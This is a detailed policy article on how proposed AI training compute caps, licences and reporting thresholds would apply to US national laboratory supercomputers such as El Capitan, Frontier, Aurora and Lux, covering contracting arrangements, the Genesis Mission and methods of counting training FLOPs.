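# Government supercomputers and national laboratories under proposed AI training compute caps

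## Compute caps, licences and government computing

A compute cap is a ban on training an artificial intelligence model with more than a stated amount of computation. Researchers have proposed caps to stop or slow the development of the most capable AI systems, and legislators and some AI companies have backed milder rules based on the same measure. Most of the debate concerns private companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, because they train the largest models. Governments also use computing on a large scale. The United States Department of Energy owns some of the world's fastest supercomputers, military and intelligence agencies rent commercial data centres isolated from the public internet, and several countries pay public institutes to train national models. Whether a cap would cover this computing depends on its wording, and sometimes on long-standing constitutional doctrines.

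### From operations to training compute

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers that a computer adjusts, step by step, until the model predicts its training data well. Each addition or multiplication in this process counts as one operation, or FLOP (floating-point operation). A training run is the whole process for one model, and for the largest models it uses thousands of specialised chips for months. Training compute is the total number of operations in the run. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares that total to the distance a car has travelled. Chip speed, measured in operations per second, is a separate quantity, so a slow machine can still reach a very large total if it runs for long enough.

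Regulators would rather measure danger directly, but they usually cannot do so in time. Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that people often learn what a system can do only after its developer has trained or even released it. By contrast, a developer can estimate a training run's compute in advance from the plan for the run, and an auditor can check the figure afterwards. Few organisations can afford the amounts of compute in question, so a high threshold does not affect universities and small firms.

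Scaling laws link compute to capability. As developers add compute, data and model size, a model's loss (its error when predicting material it has not seen) falls along a fairly smooth curve. Practical abilities improve less smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites GPT-3, an OpenAI language model whose early versions scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until training compute reached about 2×10²² operations, when scores jumped. Compute therefore predicts a model's general strength fairly well but its specific abilities poorly. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) rates compute lower still as a guide to risk, calling it a "very imperfect proxy" whose merit is that people can measure it.

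Some critics question whether any particular amount of compute marks a change in a model's risk, as the computer scientist Sara Hooker does in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that better algorithms have had the same effect as doubling compute about every nine months. Refinements after the main training run can add as much ability as a fivefold increase in training compute, and in some cases more than a twentyfold increase. Specialised models can be dangerous even when they are small. When researchers used MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, to look for poisons, it produced tens of thousands of candidate molecules in under six hours. The compute used to run a finished model also matters. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), finds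 that longer tasks need larger compute budgets, so a test with a tight budget can understate a model's ability.

In December 2026 Anthropic reported that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that several American rules have used. Company co-founder Sam McCandlish said that this threshold alone could miss strong models, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). Anthropic has recommended a threshold ten times lower since June. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the same day as McCandlish's statement, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), considered basing limits on pretraining loss instead and found that this also had drawbacks.

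In *backslashN's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter backslashN (2026) took the disclosure as bad news for treaties that depend on monitoring the biggest clusters, since smaller, unmonitored ones may soon be enough. Exempting government computers from a cap raises a similar problem. Such an exemption mattered little so long as a frontier model needed far more computation than a scientific supercomputer could supply, but the less computation a strong model needs, the more the exemption matters.

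### Reporting, permission and prohibition

Suppose a developer plans to train a model on twenty thousand chips for three months, using more compute than the applicable threshold.

Under a reporting duty, a developer must tell the government about a training run but can go ahead without approval. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked on taking office, called for companies to report their planned training, the results of their safety tests and the protective measures they had taken. The order gave officials no power to stop the training.

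Under a licence, the developer has to wait for official permission, and the effect depends largely on whether that wait comes before training or before release. Belfield describes a path on which companies at first only notify the government of a run, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually need approval before they start, as people already do for rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments. A separate "release gate" would come after training. The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced in December 2026, is of this second kind. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that it requires approval before a company can release an advanced model. Under such a rule, the three-month run would go ahead, and the developer would find out at the end whether anyone outside could use the result. The United States may already have something close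 to a licence. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the Trump administration's framework for new models as de facto licensing, but the administration has not published the text, so outsiders cannot tell which models it covers.

A cap makes any training run above a set size illegal, and the developer cannot seek permission for it, however good the safety evidence. The clearest example is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of human extinction from advanced AI. The treaty, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), combines a cap with a licence. It would ban all runs above an upper limit, require approval and monitoring for runs between that limit and a lower one, and leave smaller runs unrestricted.

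These categories overlap in practice. Some proposed caps exempt certain bodies or runs, such as a multinational safety consortium or runs with strong evidence of safety, and for a body that qualifies, the cap works much like a licence. A bill can also authorise an agency to set a cap without containing one itself. The SAFE AI Act, a House discussion draft that Hashim and colleagues consider the strongest of the current federal bills, would let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre hold companies to bounds "on inputs to the development of frontier models", of which compute is the most obvious.

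A weapons laboratory could probably accept a reporting duty if the official who received the report held the right clearance. A licence requirement would let one department veto another's programme. A cap would rule out the programme no matter which department wanted it.

### Three questions to ask of any rule

Whether a rule covers government training comes down to whom it binds, what activity it counts, and who can enforce it.

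Most proposals bind "developers", and most drafters have companies in mind. Belfield addresses the duties in the domestic scheme to "companies" throughout, but also proposes that the United States and its allies carry out frontier training themselves in a public-private partnership. This would make governments partners in the activity that the domestic rules regulate. A statute that used "person" instead of "company" would not settle whether the rules cover governments, because American courts presume that "person" excludes the government unless the text shows otherwise.

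A cluster-based rule avoids part of this difficulty by placing its duties on whoever owns or runs the computers. Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (Nvidia AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored facility. As written, that would cover a ministry's machine room as well as a company's. Drafters can also deliberately exempt governments. *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* (Weil, Arnold and colleagues, 2025), a submission to a Californian policy group, includes governments that provide a valuable service at little or no cost in its list of exclusions worth considering. The stated concern is that such bodies adopt useful technology too slowly, which applies much more to a benefits office than to a weapons laboratory.

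Which activity a rule regulates matters because governments often build AI systems for their own use. A rule that applies only when a developer releases a model to the public would not cover an intelligence agency that trains one for its own analysts. The SAFE AI Act draft would have government evaluators test models before internal deployment too. The type of computation also matters, because a scientific supercomputer spends much of its time simulating climate, materials or nuclear explosions, which uses an enormous number of operations without training an AI model.

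Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE and MONITOR bills and a third, the FRONTIER Act, would all put a new regulator in the Commerce Department. That regulator could block a company's model, but it is much less clear that it could block one from another cabinet department. Belfield prefers to deny advanced chips to firms that refuse oversight, but to apply this to its own projects, the government would have to deny chips to itself. To enforce a treaty, Scher and colleagues rely on other states, which would begin with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans and could then disrupt a forbidden project.

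### Who owns and runs the machines

"Government computer" is a loose term. In the simplest case, an agency owns the machine and its own civil servants operate it. The US government both owns and operates only one of the Energy Department's national laboratories, the National Energy Technology Laboratory, according to Bureauify's web guide *DOE National Laboratories*. The others are contractor-operated laboratories, which the government owns and a company, university or consortium runs under contract. Military and intelligence agencies also do government work on private hardware by renting classified cloud regions, sets of data centres that a commercial provider builds and operates for secret data and keeps apart from the public internet. Abroad, a public research institute or a university may develop a national model, and the developer's legal distance from the state varies by country.

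Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, which designs nuclear weapons, is an example of the contractor arrangement. During the Manhattan Project, the federal government asked the University of California to run the laboratory. The government owned the site, buildings and equipment, and the university supplied the managers and employees. The current contract keeps this division, as set out in *Solicitation, Offer and Award* (2017) from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after nuclear weapons. An NNSA contracting officer signs for the government and awarded the contract, worth about $11.4 billion, in June 2018 to Triad National Security, LLC, a company that the research non-profit Battelle, the Texas A&M University System and the University of California formed to run the laboratory.

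Triad employs the staff at Los Alamos, but a supercomputer there belongs to the government even if Triad orders it. Triad's contract includes the Energy Department's standard property clause, which passes title directly from the vendor to the government when the government bears the cost. A stop-work clause lets the contracting officer halt all or part of the work by written order, so the government could already stop a training run at Los Alamos without any AI statute. The contract also covers "strategic partnership projects", which the laboratory carries out for outside sponsors, so a body other than the Energy Department could commission a model.

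Congress chose this hybrid deliberately. A committee passage in the Department of Energy's *DOE Management and Operating Contracts Guide* explains that management contracts would let a government monopoly on bomb material draw on the skill of American industry. The Atomic Energy Commission, a forerunner of the department, later likened its dealings with contractors to those between a company and its branch offices. A contractor's lawyer could quote that comparison to argue that the laboratory's work is the government's own, and a regulator could reply that a private company signed the contract. Everyday practice supports both arguments. The department's *Authorization to Place Orders Under General Services Administration (GSA) Contracts* (2025) allowed UT-Battelle, the company that runs Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, to buy through supply contracts that the government negotiates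 for its own agencies. The contractor is not always a company. The department's *DOE/NNSA Site Facility Management Contracts* (2026) lists the Regents of the University of California, the governing board of a state university, as the contractor for Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory.

### One run in three hands

A company could train a model in its own data centre, Triad's staff could train an identical one at Los Alamos, and civil servants at a federal agency could train another on a machine the agency owns and operates. All three would use the same code, data, chips and number of operations.

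A rule that counts training compute gives the same result in all three cases, because the amount of compute used does not depend on who pays for it. Only a rule about release would treat the cases differently, because the company will want to sell its model and the other two may never release theirs.

Who the rule binds does change from case to case. The company is clearly a developer. A developer-based rule also seems to fit Triad, a private body whose employees did the training, but Triad could argue that the real developer is the department, which owns the machine, pays for the work and sets the mission. A cluster-based rule would bind the department if it places the duty on the owner of the computers, or Triad if it places the duty on the operator. The agency that did its own training is bound only if the rule covers federal agencies, and under American law Congress usually has to say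 that it does.

Enforcement is where private and government computing differ most. A regulator can fine a private company or block its model. It can also try to fine Triad, the Energy Department's contractor, but the department could end up paying the penalty for a run it ordered. Federal cost rules generally bar reimbursement of a contractor's fines, except those that result from following the contract or the contracting officer's written instructions. If Commerce took action against the agency itself, it would be pursuing another part of the executive branch. Both answer to the president, who could settle the dispute before it reached court.

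## What US government supercomputers could train

The Energy Department's three fastest computers are El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, Frontier at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Aurora at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. All three were in service in November 2026, when they placed second, third and fourth in the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers. LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen, placed first, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). The department is also acquiring newer machines with AI as a main purpose, and the first, Lux at Oak Ridge, opened in November 2026.

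### Why the ranking understates AI speed

The TOP500 ranks supercomputers by how fast they solve a large set of linear equations using 64-bit numbers, which carry about sixteen decimal digits. Simulations, such as those of nuclear explosions, need that precision because rounding errors would otherwise accumulate over millions of time steps and make the results useless. Training a neural network tolerates much lower precision because each step only has to move the model in roughly the right direction, and later steps correct small errors. Developers therefore do most of the arithmetic with 16-bit numbers, and increasingly with 8-bit ones. Shorter numbers need smaller multiplication circuits and take less time to fetch from memory, so the same chip performs far more operations per second.

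For El Capitan, TOP500 (2026) lists a measured speed of 1.81 exaflops and a theoretical peak of 2.82. (An exaflop is a billion billion operations per second, and a petaflop is a thousandth of that.) At 16 bits, the machine's peak is about 44 exaflops, or about sixteen times the listed peak. This ratio varies from chip to chip, so the ranking also puts machines in the wrong order for AI. Lux entered the November list in only 14th place, with 221 petaflops. Oak Ridge National Laboratory gives Lux's peak as 317 petaflops at 64 bits and 20 exaflops at 8 bits, which is 63 times as high.

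Manufacturers' headline figures, by contrast, overstate training speed. Nvidia advertised "2,200 exaflops" for Equinox and Solstice, two machines planned for Argonne with a total of 110,000 of its Blackwell chips. HotHardware's *NVIDIA And Oracle Collaborate On Beastly 100K Blackwell GPU AI Supercomputer* warned that the number needed decoding. It works out to 20 petaflops per chip, which a Blackwell chip reaches only with 4-bit numbers and sparsity, a shortcut that skips multiplications by zero when half the model's numbers are zeros in a fixed pattern. Training runs rarely use either. At 16 bits without sparsity, each chip reaches about 2.5 petaflops, or about 275 exaflops for both machines, an eighth of the advertised figure.

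The HPL-MxP benchmark falls between the two extremes. It solves the same type of equations as the main ranking's benchmark but does most of the work in low precision, then refines the result to 64-bit accuracy. *El Capitan Retains 1 as JUPITER Becomes Europe's First Exascale System* (TOP500, 2025) lists El Capitan, Aurora and Frontier in the first three places on HPL-MxP. El Capitan scored 16.7 exaflops (also reported by SiliconANGLE, 2025), a little under 40 percent of its 16-bit peak.

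### The machines

The table lists peak throughput at 16 bits without sparsity.

| Machine | Owner | Operator | Chips | Peak (exaflops) | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | Energy Department (NNSA) | Lawrence Livermore National Security, LLC | 45,000 AMD MI300A | 44 | Running |
| Frontier | Energy Department | UT-Battelle | 38,416 AMD MI250X | 15 | Running |
| Aurora | Energy Department | UChicago Argonne, LLC | 63,744 Intel GPU Max | 53 | Running |
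| Lux | Joint investment with AMD | UT-Battelle | About 4,000 AMD MI355X | 10 | Running |
| Equinox | Partnership with Nvidia and Oracle | Unclear | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | 25 | Due 2026, status unclear |
| Solstice | Partnership with Nvidia and Oracle | Unclear | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell | 250 | Planned, no date |
| Doudna | Energy Department | Regents of the University of California | Nvidia Vera Rubin | – | Due 2026, status unclear |
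| Discovery | Energy Department | UT-Battelle | AMD MI430X | – | Delivery in 2028 |
| Mission and Vision | Energy Department (NNSA) | Triad | Nvidia Vera Rubin | – | Planned |

The chip counts for El Capitan and Frontier come from the core counts in their TOP500 entries. El Capitan has 11,340,000 cores, and each chip contains 252 (24 general-purpose cores and 228 graphics units), which makes 45,000 chips. Throughput is the number of chips times the manufacturer's 16-bit rate per chip, which is 0.98 petaflops for El Capitan, 0.38 for Frontier and 0.84 for Aurora. Lux's throughput is instead half its 8-bit peak.

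These figures are upper limits, and real programs fall far short of some of them. Aurora has the highest theoretical peak of the working machines but finished behind El Capitan on the mixed-precision benchmark. Before Lux arrived, Oak Ridge director Stephen Streiffer told Reuters that it would have three times El Capitan's AI performance, according to SiliconANGLE. At equal precision, El Capitan's peak is about four times Lux's, so he was presumably comparing two different measures.

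Lux is the only one of the newer machines that was clearly in service by late 2026. Amir (2026), in *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*, calls it "the first Genesis Mission supercomputer", referring to the government's AI-for-science programme. This suggests that Equinox, which is part of the same programme, was not yet working, although E&E News' *DOE teams with Oracle, Nvidia to build its largest AI supercomputer* gave its delivery date as the first half of 2026. The department gave no date for Solstice, which Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and partners to build seven AI supercomputers for the U.S. gov't* describes as a 200-megawatt second phase. Argonne is also getting three smaller Nvidia systems. Minerva and Tara are for running finished models, and Janus is for teaching staff.

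The status of Berkeley's Doudna is also uncertain. Berkeley Lab's *DOE Announces New Supercomputer Powered by Dell and NVIDIA* (2025) promised it for 2026. In March 2026 the laboratory was still taking delivery of Cech, a test system with 144 Blackwell chips on which staff could rehearse the installation (Berkeley Lab, 2026). Los Alamos has ordered two machines, Mission and Vision, from the manufacturer HPE, according to IT Brief UK. NNSA intends Mission for classified weapons work and Vision for unclassified science.

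The National Science Foundation, like the Energy Department, funds large computers. It paid for Horizon at the University of Texas at Austin, and the machine admitted its first users in November 2026. *Horizon Opens to Early Users* (Yarbrough 2026) calls it the country's most powerful academic supercomputer. Because a state university operates Horizon, a rule that exempted only federal bodies might still cover it.

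### Private clusters

Companies have much larger machines. Amazon said in October 2025 that Project Rainier, a cluster it built for Anthropic, already contained nearly half a million of its Trainium2 chips. At 16-bit precision, those chips total about 330 exaflops, roughly three times as much as El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora combined. The data-centre developer Crusoe planned to finish a campus for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, in 2026. It designed each of the eight buildings to hold up to 50,000 of Nvidia's GB200 units. If the units are single Blackwell chips, the full campus would reach about 1,000 exaflops, four times as much as Solstice.

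Electricity use is a useful second measure because it doesn't depend on the choice of numerical precision. El Capitan draws about 30 megawatts, Solstice is to draw 200, and Crusoe planned 1,200 for Abilene. The gap has also affected the supercomputer ranking. Only 27 new machines joined the November 2026 list, the fewest in its history, and Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, links this to AI data centres' demand for new hardware.

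The laboratories are large enough to matter. Most of the models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and El Capitan could perform that number of operations in a matter of months if a single training run used the whole machine. The laboratories would probably find researchers, data and algorithms harder to obtain than chips, since the companies keep many of their training methods secret.

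### What the laboratories have trained

The best-known large-model work on a government machine is a set of speed tests. In *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models* (2023), Dash and colleagues at Oak Ridge ran models with 22 billion, 175 billion and one trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). A trillion-parameter model needs at least 14 terabytes of memory during training, and each Frontier GPU had 64 gigabytes, so the team had to split the model among many GPUs and find an arrangement that kept idle time low. The largest test used 3,072 GPUs and reached about 32 percent of their peak throughput, compared with 38 percent for the smallest model.

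These tests showed that Frontier's AMD hardware, on which few people had trained language models, could efficiently train a trillion-parameter model. The team ran only enough steps to measure speed, so the tests did not produce a useful model. A complete run would have taken about 1.2×10²⁶ operations, assuming twenty tokens (word fragments) of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb, and about six operations per parameter per token.

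AuroraGPT, Argonne's project to build language models for science, has made more progress with much smaller models. In 2023 Intel, which supplied Aurora's chips, spoke of a trillion-parameter model for the machine. The project's researchers have since described a model with 7 billion parameters and a training set of about 2 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, training it would take about 8×10²² operations, less than a thousandth of 10²⁶. A laboratory can still learn from training a model of this size how to prepare scientific text and keep a long run going when chips fail.

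Biology models have used even less compute. For *GenSLMs* (2022), a team led from Argonne trained models of up to 25 billion parameters on more than 110 million gene sequences from microbes, then adapted them with 1.5 million coronavirus genomes to identify worrying variants. The training runs took about 1.6×10²¹ operations in total, on several machines, including Argonne's Polaris and one of Nvidia's own. No general threshold would cover such a model. A few rules set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, on the view that even a small one could help someone design a pathogen. A laboratory is more likely to reach that lower threshold before a general one.

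Some of the AI work on these machines is training models to support simulations. El Capitan's users have combined deep learning with detailed simulations of how proteins fold, IT Brief UK reports. Researchers on Frontier have cut one analysis of plant images from 168 hours to under a minute, according to AMD. Neither example requires a general-purpose model.

### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 and put the Energy Department in charge. The order requires the department to connect its supercomputers, scientific data and laboratories in one platform, where researchers would train scientific models and use AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) to test hypotheses. The stated aim is to double the country's scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year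 In*). In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, put federal commitments to the programme at more than $5 billion (Burt 2026, *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*).

That month the department chose its first 278 projects. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profits four (Department of Energy, *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects*, 2026). The largest is a three-year, $60 million effort to build nuclear plants faster and run them more cheaply. Los Alamos and Sandia, both weapons laboratories, lead 13 projects on subjects such as fusion, nuclear fuel and critical minerals (Horwath, *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission*, 2026). Burt's list of the programme's national challenges also includes a military one, speeding up the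 design of weapons systems.

In October the Department of Energy announced twelve larger awards worth $159 million in total, or about $13 million each. *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) says that they will advance "Super Intelligence (SI)" for science. In AI policy, "superintelligence" usually means a system far more capable than people at almost everything, which several of the proposed treaties are meant to prevent. The projects are much narrower. Commonwealth Fusion Systems will build a digital copy of its experimental fusion reactor to work out how best to operate the reactor. A team at the University of California San Diego will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold so that others can train models on it. Fermilab, a particle-physics laboratory, will design microchips that survive radiation and extreme cold, and a Berkeley-led group wants to make particle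 accelerators run themselves.

"SI" seems to be the department's new name for what it called AI a few months earlier. The July announcement described the same programme in terms of AI. One October project has "AI-extended" in its title and "will harness SI" in its description. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's page about Lux attributes 8-bit throughput to "SI training" in one place and to "AI training" in another. Most of the money goes to scientists with a specific problem and a good deal of data, though a reader who took "SI" literally would think the department was building what a treaty might ban.

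Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne expands nation's AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships* says that researchers will use Equinox and Solstice to "develop and train new frontier models and reasoning models for open science". In August 2026 the Department of Energy also launched a Genesis Open Models Initiative, which appears in the news listings of its *The Genesis Mission* (2025). Both show an intention to build models, but neither is evidence that a laboratory has started a frontier-scale run. Solstice, the machine best suited to such a run, has no delivery date.

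For now, most Genesis teams depend on models that companies have trained. The July winners get access to commercial models, agent software and the laboratories' computers through a shared platform. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that 11 companies committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits in October, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI. Anthropic and Google are also contributing. Burt reports that Microsoft had already offered $60 million, including $40 million in Azure cloud credit. The donors valued their own products, so these sums are not comparable with cash grants.

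A compute cap would affect teams in the programme only indirectly if they use a company's model to plan experiments, because they train nothing themselves but the cap could limit the models that companies offer. If a team uses its Azure credits for training, a rule for private data centres would apply as usual, because Microsoft owns the machine even though the government sponsors the work.

### Shared time

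A machine's peak throughput is a poor guide to what any one project can do with it. Doudna will serve 11,000 researchers, according to The Express Tribune's *US Dept of Energy's Doudna supercomputer to use Nvidia, Dell tech* (2025). El Capitan mainly simulates nuclear weapons so that NNSA can maintain them without explosive tests. A training run that occupied either machine for several months would displace much other work, and the department's scientists already watch for such diversions. Zhang notes that Darío Gil, the under secretary who leads Genesis, has had to answer reports that his office was diverting research funds to it.

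Oak Ridge has published figures that show how time on Lux is divided. The machine offers 3.5 million node-hours a year, with eight GPUs per node. That equals 400 nodes running continuously, although Lux has more than 500. Half of the time goes to the Genesis Mission and half to paying users, including AMD. The smallest purchase is 175,000 node-hours over six months, enough to run 3,200 GPUs for eighteen days. At a third of peak speed, this would give a customer roughly 4×10²⁴ operations, a serious training run but well short of 10²⁶.

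Genesis teams were still learning to use the platform in the autumn of 2026. Argonne National Laboratory's *Genesis Mission* (2026), the page for a three-day workshop in October, promised each award team a "strong starting point" for connecting its existing work to the system. The government could still give one project priority. The department allocates time on its own machines, and a president who wanted a large model badly enough could order the other users to wait.

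### Who owns a partnership machine

Under the older pattern, the department pays a manufacturer for a machine and a contractor runs it. El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora follow this pattern, and Discovery will too. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL, AMD and HPE to deliver DOE's newest AI supercomputers* (2025) says that the department chose Discovery through competitive procurement and presents Lux as the first of a new type of partnership. AMD puts the combined public and private investment in Lux and Discovery at $1 billion but does not say how much is for each machine or from each investor.

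AMD is investing in Lux alongside the department, and the laboratory's computing centre operates it "on behalf of DOE". The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood understands that AMD will also buy time on the machine at cost. It is unclear from these accounts who holds title to Lux. The property clause that gives the department title to the computers at Los Alamos may not cover hardware that AMD paid for. Oracle's role is also unclear, because the first announcement gave its cloud business a part in Lux, but Lockwood noticed that the references to Oracle disappeared in early 2026.

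There is even less information about the Argonne machines. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025) refers to "shared investments and shared computing power", which suggests that the companies will get some of the machine time in return for their investment. Lockwood found it unclear who would pay for Solstice or where it would be located, though Verdict reports that both machines will be on Argonne's campus. Lockwood thinks Equinox will be an Oracle cloud region inside the laboratory's data centre. If he is right, Oracle might own and run a "government supercomputer", with the department as host and main customer.

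A cap would be awkward to apply to a company that buys time on Lux and trains a model there. A developer-based rule would bind the company as it would anywhere else. A cluster-based rule would bind the department, its contractor or possibly AMD, and an exemption for government computers could then shelter a private training run. The department also plans to let private developers build AI data centres on its land, according to the Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). An exemption for computing "at" a federal site, instead of computing that the government owns, would cover those data centres as well.

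## How training compute is counted on a scientific supercomputer

The compute thresholds in existing and proposed rules range from 10²² to 10²⁶ operations. Some apply to a model's whole training history and others to a single run, and the rules differ on whether a 64-bit operation counts for more than a 16-bit one. This difference in how operations are weighted can change the total by a factor of four for a laboratory whose machine alternates between physics and AI, but it hardly matters for a company that trains only with low-precision numbers.

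### The thresholds

| Threshold | Source | What it measures | Effect above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations | US executive order (2023) and Commerce proposal (2024) | One model (order) or one training run (proposal) | Report |
| 10²⁵ operations | EU AI Act | All compute used to train a general-purpose model | Presumption of "systemic risk", with safety duties |
| 10²⁴ operations | Draft treaty | One training run | Ban |
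| 10²³ operations | US executive order (2023) | One model trained mainly on biological sequences | Report |
| 10²³ operations | EU guidelines | A model that generates language, or images or video from text | Probably a general-purpose model |
| 10²³ operations | Draft treaty | One run of further training on an existing model | Ban |
| 10²² operations | Draft treaty | One training run | Approval and monitoring |
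| 10²⁰ operations per second | US executive order (2023) and Commerce proposal (2024) | Peak speed of a networked cluster | Report |
| 16 H100-equivalents (1.6×10¹⁶ per second at 16 bits) | Draft treaty | Peak speed of a cluster | Only in a monitored facility |

The 2023 order is Executive Order 14110. The Commerce Department proposed detailed rules under it in the Federal Register (2024), but President Trump revoked the order before they became final. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act still use the 10²⁶ figure, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology report. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets the AI Act, the European Union's main AI law. The Commission bases its enforcement on these guidelines, though they do not bind developers. The treaty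 figures come from Scher and colleagues.

The two cluster thresholds are much further apart than the training thresholds. A machine could be 6,300 times faster than the treaty's limit and still not have to report under the American threshold. Scher and colleagues list "every supercomputer" among the clusters they mean to cover, and even Cech, the 144-chip test system at Berkeley, would exceed their limit more than twentyfold. The website If Anyone Builds It, which has a nearly identical treaty text, describes the limit as twice the level described as clearly safe in the book of the same name, and "likely still safe for some time yet".

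### Which operations count

Almost all the arithmetic in a neural network is multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. A chip does both in one step, so an engineer could count that step as one operation or two. The Commerce Department proposed counting it as two, which is the industry convention. Epoch AI, a research group that maintains a database of notable models, does the same. Counting it as one would halve the total for the same training run.

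Commerce also proposed to measure a cluster's peak speed without sparsity, the shortcut that skips multiplications by zero. El Capitan's peak is about 44 exaflops at 16 bits and 88 at 8 bits, just below the threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second (100 exaflops). Counting sparsity would double the 8-bit figure to 176 and put it well over. Aurora could exceed the threshold even without sparsity, because its chips reach about 1.06 × 10²⁰ operations per second on 8-bit integers and the proposal covers integer operations. But the threshold applies only to speed "for AI training", and developers seldom train with 8-bit integers, so Argonne could argue for the 16-bit figure of 53 exaflops.

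The definition of a cluster might exempt El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora. The executive order covered chips in one data centre with network connections faster than 100 gigabits per second. Commerce proposed to drop the single-site condition and raise the speed threshold to 300. All three machines use HPE's Slingshot network, which has several links to a node, each carrying 200 gigabits per second. The proposal does not specify whether the threshold applies to each link or to a node's combined links. If it applies to each link, none of the three would count as a reportable cluster, however fast its chips were.

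The rules also differ on precision. The European Commission and Epoch AI count every operation equally, whether it uses 8 bits or 64. Under the draft treaty, a developer would count operations both directly and in 16-bit equivalents, then use the higher total. Scher and colleagues give no conversion formula for a training run, but their formula for chip speed multiplies operations by the number of bits. On that basis, a 64-bit operation would count as four 16-bit operations, and an 8-bit operation as half of one.

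A run of 10²⁴ operations at 8 bits would convert to 5×10²³, but the plain count is higher, so the developer must use 10²⁴. The same run at 64 bits would count as 4×10²⁴. Using the higher count stops developers from lowering their totals by switching to shorter numbers. It also raises the total for anyone who trains with longer numbers. AI companies almost never do this, but a laboratory might when it builds a small network into an existing simulation code.

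### Estimating a training run

For a standard language model, a planner can estimate training compute from two numbers:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training compute is approximately 6 × P × D operations, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, the model performs one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations each. The European Commission gives the example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, for which the formula yields 7.5×10²² operations. The formula suits models that use all their parameters for every token. For a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, P should be the number of active parameters.

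The other method starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Training compute is calculated by multiplying the number of chips, the running time in seconds, each chip's peak speed and the utilisation, which is the fraction of peak speed achieved. On a shared supercomputer, the scheduling software already records the chips and hours for every job, so utilisation is the main uncertainty. In one of the Commission's examples, a model took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s. That comes to about 6.5×10²³ operations at an assumed utilisation of 50 percent, but would be 4.2×10²³ at the 32 percent that Oak Ridge measured in its largest test on Frontier. In its guidelines, the Commission allows an error of 30 percent either way and asks developers to document their assumptions.

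The two methods can give different totals even when both use accurate figures. To save memory, engineers often discard intermediate results during training and recalculate them when needed. If they repeat the whole forward pass, the work rises from six operations per parameter per token to eight, an increase of a third. The European Commission lets developers leave this repeated work out of their count. The draft treaty refers to "total operations", which seems to include it.

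Suppose a machine has a peak of 10²⁰ operations per second and a training run achieves 40 percent of it, or 4×10¹⁹ per second. The run reaches 10²⁴ operations in 25,000 seconds (about 7 hours) and 10²⁶ in 2.5 million seconds (about 29 days). The table gives the same calculation for smaller systems, using their 16-bit peaks and assuming one run occupies the whole machine.

| Total operations | 16 H100s | Lux | El Capitan | Peak of 10²⁰ per second |
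|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 18 days | 42 minutes | 9 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 10²³ | 6 months | 7 hours | 1.6 hours | 42 minutes |
| 10²⁴ | 5 years | 3 days | 16 hours | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ | 50 years | 29 days | 7 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁶ | 500 years | 9.5 months | 66 days | 29 days |

The first column shows how the treaty's two kinds of limit fit together. A group with 16 unmonitored H100s would have to train for about five years to break the ban on runs above 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues estimate that such a group would need around a week to reach 10²², but that assumes the chips run at peak speed.

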